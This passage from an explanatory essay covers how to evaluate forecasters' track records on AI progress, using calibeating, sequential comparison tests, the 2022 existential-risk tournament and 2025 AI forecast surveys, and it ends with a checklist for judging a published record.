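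Calibeating can make forecasts worse when the record is short. Suppose B's four 80% questions resolve in the order yes, yes, no, yes. The reader copies B's first forecast in each bin and then uses the frequency of yes so far in that bin, so the corrected forecasts for these four questions are 80%, 100%, 100% and 67%. The third forecast gives 100% to a question that resolves no. Over all ten questions, the corrected Brier score is 0.116, worse than B's 0.082.

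After *t* questions on which the forecaster has used *N* different probabilities, the corrected score is above the refinement part by at most

(*N* ÷ *t*) × (ln(*t* ÷ *N*) + 1)

For a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10%, *N* is at most 11, and the bound is then 0.35 after 100 questions, 0.06 after 1,000 and 0.009 after 10,000. Few AI forecasters have answered enough questions for the guarantee to help, but a reader can still use judgement to correct a large and obvious bias.

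The same method can combine several people's forecasts by using a bin for each combination, as in cross-calibration. In the long run, this does at least as well as correcting the best forecaster alone. But two forecasters who round to the nearest 10% need up to 121 bins, which raises the bound after 1,000 questions from 0.06 to 0.38.

### Comparing two forecasters at any time

If two people have answered the same questions and one has a better score, the difference may be luck. An ordinary significance test gives too many false alarms if the judge repeats it after every question. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with a confidence sequence, a range for the true difference that the judge updates after every question. There is a 95% probability that every range in the sequence contains the true difference, so the judge can stop at any time for any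 reason.

The method works as follows:

1. After each question, subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's.
2. Average the differences so far.
3. Put a margin around the average that allows for luck at every stage.
4. Declare one forecaster better so far if the range excludes zero.

The true difference here is the average expected difference in scores, given the real chance of each event. Those chances can change in any way from one question to the next, and can even depend on the forecasts, so the method does not require a stable distribution.

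In the simplest version, the margin is about 3/√*t* when tuned for *t* questions, which gives 0.68 for 20 questions, 0.30 for 100 and 0.10 for 1,000. Detecting a Brier gap of 0.05 would take around 3,700 questions. Choe and Ramdas's main version gives a narrower margin when the two scores rarely differ by much, but it still needs far more than 20 questions to detect a gap of that size.

When the method was applied to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, betting odds had a lower average Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. In the equivalent betting test, the evidence that the odds were better rose from 1 to 2,979. The margin of error on the difference in scores was about 0.001, nearly 20 times narrower than the method's simple version would have given. Even so, the odds' lead became clear only after about 10,000 games.

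The baseball comparison also included a defensive forecasting method of the kind Vovk and colleagues introduced. It did worse than the odds by 0.009 to 0.014, and on average slightly worse than saying 50% for every game. Its forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series were all between 49% and 52%.

Some earlier methods for comparing forecasters test the claim that one forecaster is never better than the other in any round. If a forecaster is much worse on weekdays but slightly better on Sundays, enough data will refute that claim, which could look like evidence of skill. Choe and Ramdas instead test average performance over all rounds. The leader on this measure can still change over time. In a comparison of rain forecasts for Brussels, one method was clearly ahead in 2012, had no clear lead from late 2012 to late 2015, and was clearly ahead again in 2016.

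Two limits affect AI forecasts in particular. Log loss has no maximum, so it has to be modified. And when forecasters answer several rounds before the outcome is known, Choe and Ramdas offer only weaker tests and describe constructing a confidence sequence as an unsolved problem. Comparing two-year forecasts made every month would therefore need a cruder method.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Only 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to the AI results that later occurred.

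| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the four results together about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were unrelated. But faster progress in language models raised all the scores, so the questions partly measured the same surprise. If they are treated as a single question, the evidence favors the experts by only about 2.8 to 1, the typical ratio per question.

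Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on some other subjects, including climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a large difference in accuracy on the one subject a planner cares about.

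Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

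### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A second large record comes from a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result |
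|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

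The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because its starting value was outdated. The three companies' revenue was already around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

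Respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions about one company are very weak evidence.

Some respondents added 80% ranges. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, but only 58% did for revenue. Each percentage measures how many people were right about one outcome, so the benchmark figures are weaker evidence of good coverage than they appear. The survey collected 906 valid ranges on these seven questions, but only seven outcomes tested them. If Cybench had jumped to 100%, a large share of its 130 ranges would have missed together.

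While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores on several benchmarks. The starting FrontierMath score, for example, went from 2% to about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of 413 forecasters, but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement. The second ranking is the fairer measure because later respondents knew more.

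Cotra came third overall. On Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts were somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. People in this survey who followed AI closely predicted test scores well but commercial growth badly, so the combined record contradicts the simple story that everyone underestimates AI.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January and asks about benchmark scores, revenue, AI's effect on developers' productivity, and public opinion. Its questions run to the end of the year, so nobody can score it fully yet. Outside the survey, Cotra's January forecast and the LEAP panel's forecast of time horizons already look too low.

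### Many questions with one cause

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. A rough formula shows how much this reduces the evidence. If the forecaster's errors on *n* questions all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the questions are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five questions are worth 1.7. A hundred are worth just under 2, and no number of further questions would take the total above 2.

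Adding more benchmarks therefore soon stops helping. Readers learned more about the forecasters in the 2025 survey from their forecasts of revenue and public concern than they would have from a sixth coding test, because those forecasts could miss in a different direction from the benchmark forecasts, and they did. For the month-long project, a planner could check a forecaster's record on time horizons, maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code, and companies' spending. All three depend on general AI progress, but each can also differ from forecasts for its own reasons.

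### How the choice of questions flatters a record

Easy questions improve a forecaster's average score without any extra skill. Suppose forecaster C gives 2% to each of 40 rare events, none of which happens, and has an average Brier score of 0.24 on ten hard questions, where lower is better. Forecaster D answers only the ten hard questions and scores 0.20. C's overall score is 0.048, about a quarter of D's, although D was more accurate on the questions both answered. A fairer comparison uses only those shared questions, or subtracts from each forecaster's score the score a simple rule would get on the same questions.

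People also choose which results to publish. The AI Futures Project listed the rankings of staff members who had agreed to attach their names to their forecasts. Eli Lifland, who helped decide the outcomes and choose the scoring method, had committed to staying anonymous. The three listed rankings, 10th, 16th and 41st, are impressive, but they don't show how the whole staff did.

Large surveys also produce some excellent records by luck. If 413 people each guessed ten coin tosses, about four would get at least nine right. A high leaderboard rank is more convincing when the reader had a reason to single out that forecaster before seeing the results, or when the forecaster does well again the following year.

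How evaluators resolve questions can also affect a forecaster's record. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from 6 to 13 percentage points. The benchmark also changed during the year, with new versions of most tasks in July. The RE-Bench result covered only five of seven tasks, and untested stronger models might have scored higher. These factors were outside the forecasters' control, but they can change the ranking of forecasters with close scores.

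### From one-year skill to long-range forecasts

Some people are skilled at short-range forecasting. As Murphy and colleagues explain, most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency. Their accuracy persisted over several years of such questions. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results less probability than the experts did, which shows that this skill doesn't automatically carry over to AI.

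What short-range skill implies about distant events is even less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Accuracy and risk estimates may be unrelated, or the 38 questions, few of them about AI, may measure skill too poorly to reveal a link. Either way, a planner can't use these scores to decide whose risk estimate to believe.

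The 2025 survey gives a similar result for dates. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This group scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later (*p* = 0.39). The results therefore barely favour either date, although the AI Futures Project remarks that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. People can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about how much further AI must go after the tests are solved.

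Some questions will give better evidence about which group forecasts more accurately, though perhaps only if they resolve one way. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.

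A record is most useful for forecasts of the same kind and over a similar period. If someone has predicted METR's time-horizon measurements well six months ahead, their forecast of whether one of those measurements will reach 160 hours by June 2027 deserves extra weight. The same record is much weaker support for their views on 2035, because a feedback loop in AI research or a limit on computing power could matter far more by then.

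### Checklist for a published record

1. **Dates:** Find out when each forecast was made, and compare it only with forecasts from people who had the same information.
2. **Completeness:** Look for a full list of the forecaster's questions, including cancelled ones, and find out who chose them.
3. **Settlement:** Check who decided the outcomes, whether the test changed, and whether a small correction would alter the ranking.
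4. **Simple rivals:** On the same questions, compare the score with those of saying 50%, predicting no change and extending the trend.
5. **Sorting:** Group similar probabilities and see whether the events given high ones happened much more often than the events given low ones.
6. **Causes:** Count the separate developments that decided the answers, and treat questions that one development settled as close to a single question.
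7. **Ranges:** Check how wide the ranges were, and count the outcomes that tested them instead of the people who gave them.
8. **Match:** Ask whether the record covers the same subject and the same length of time as the forecast you need.

If only a handful of separate causes remain after these checks, the forecaster should start with the same weight as the other models and people in the pool, and that weight should change as new outcomes come in.
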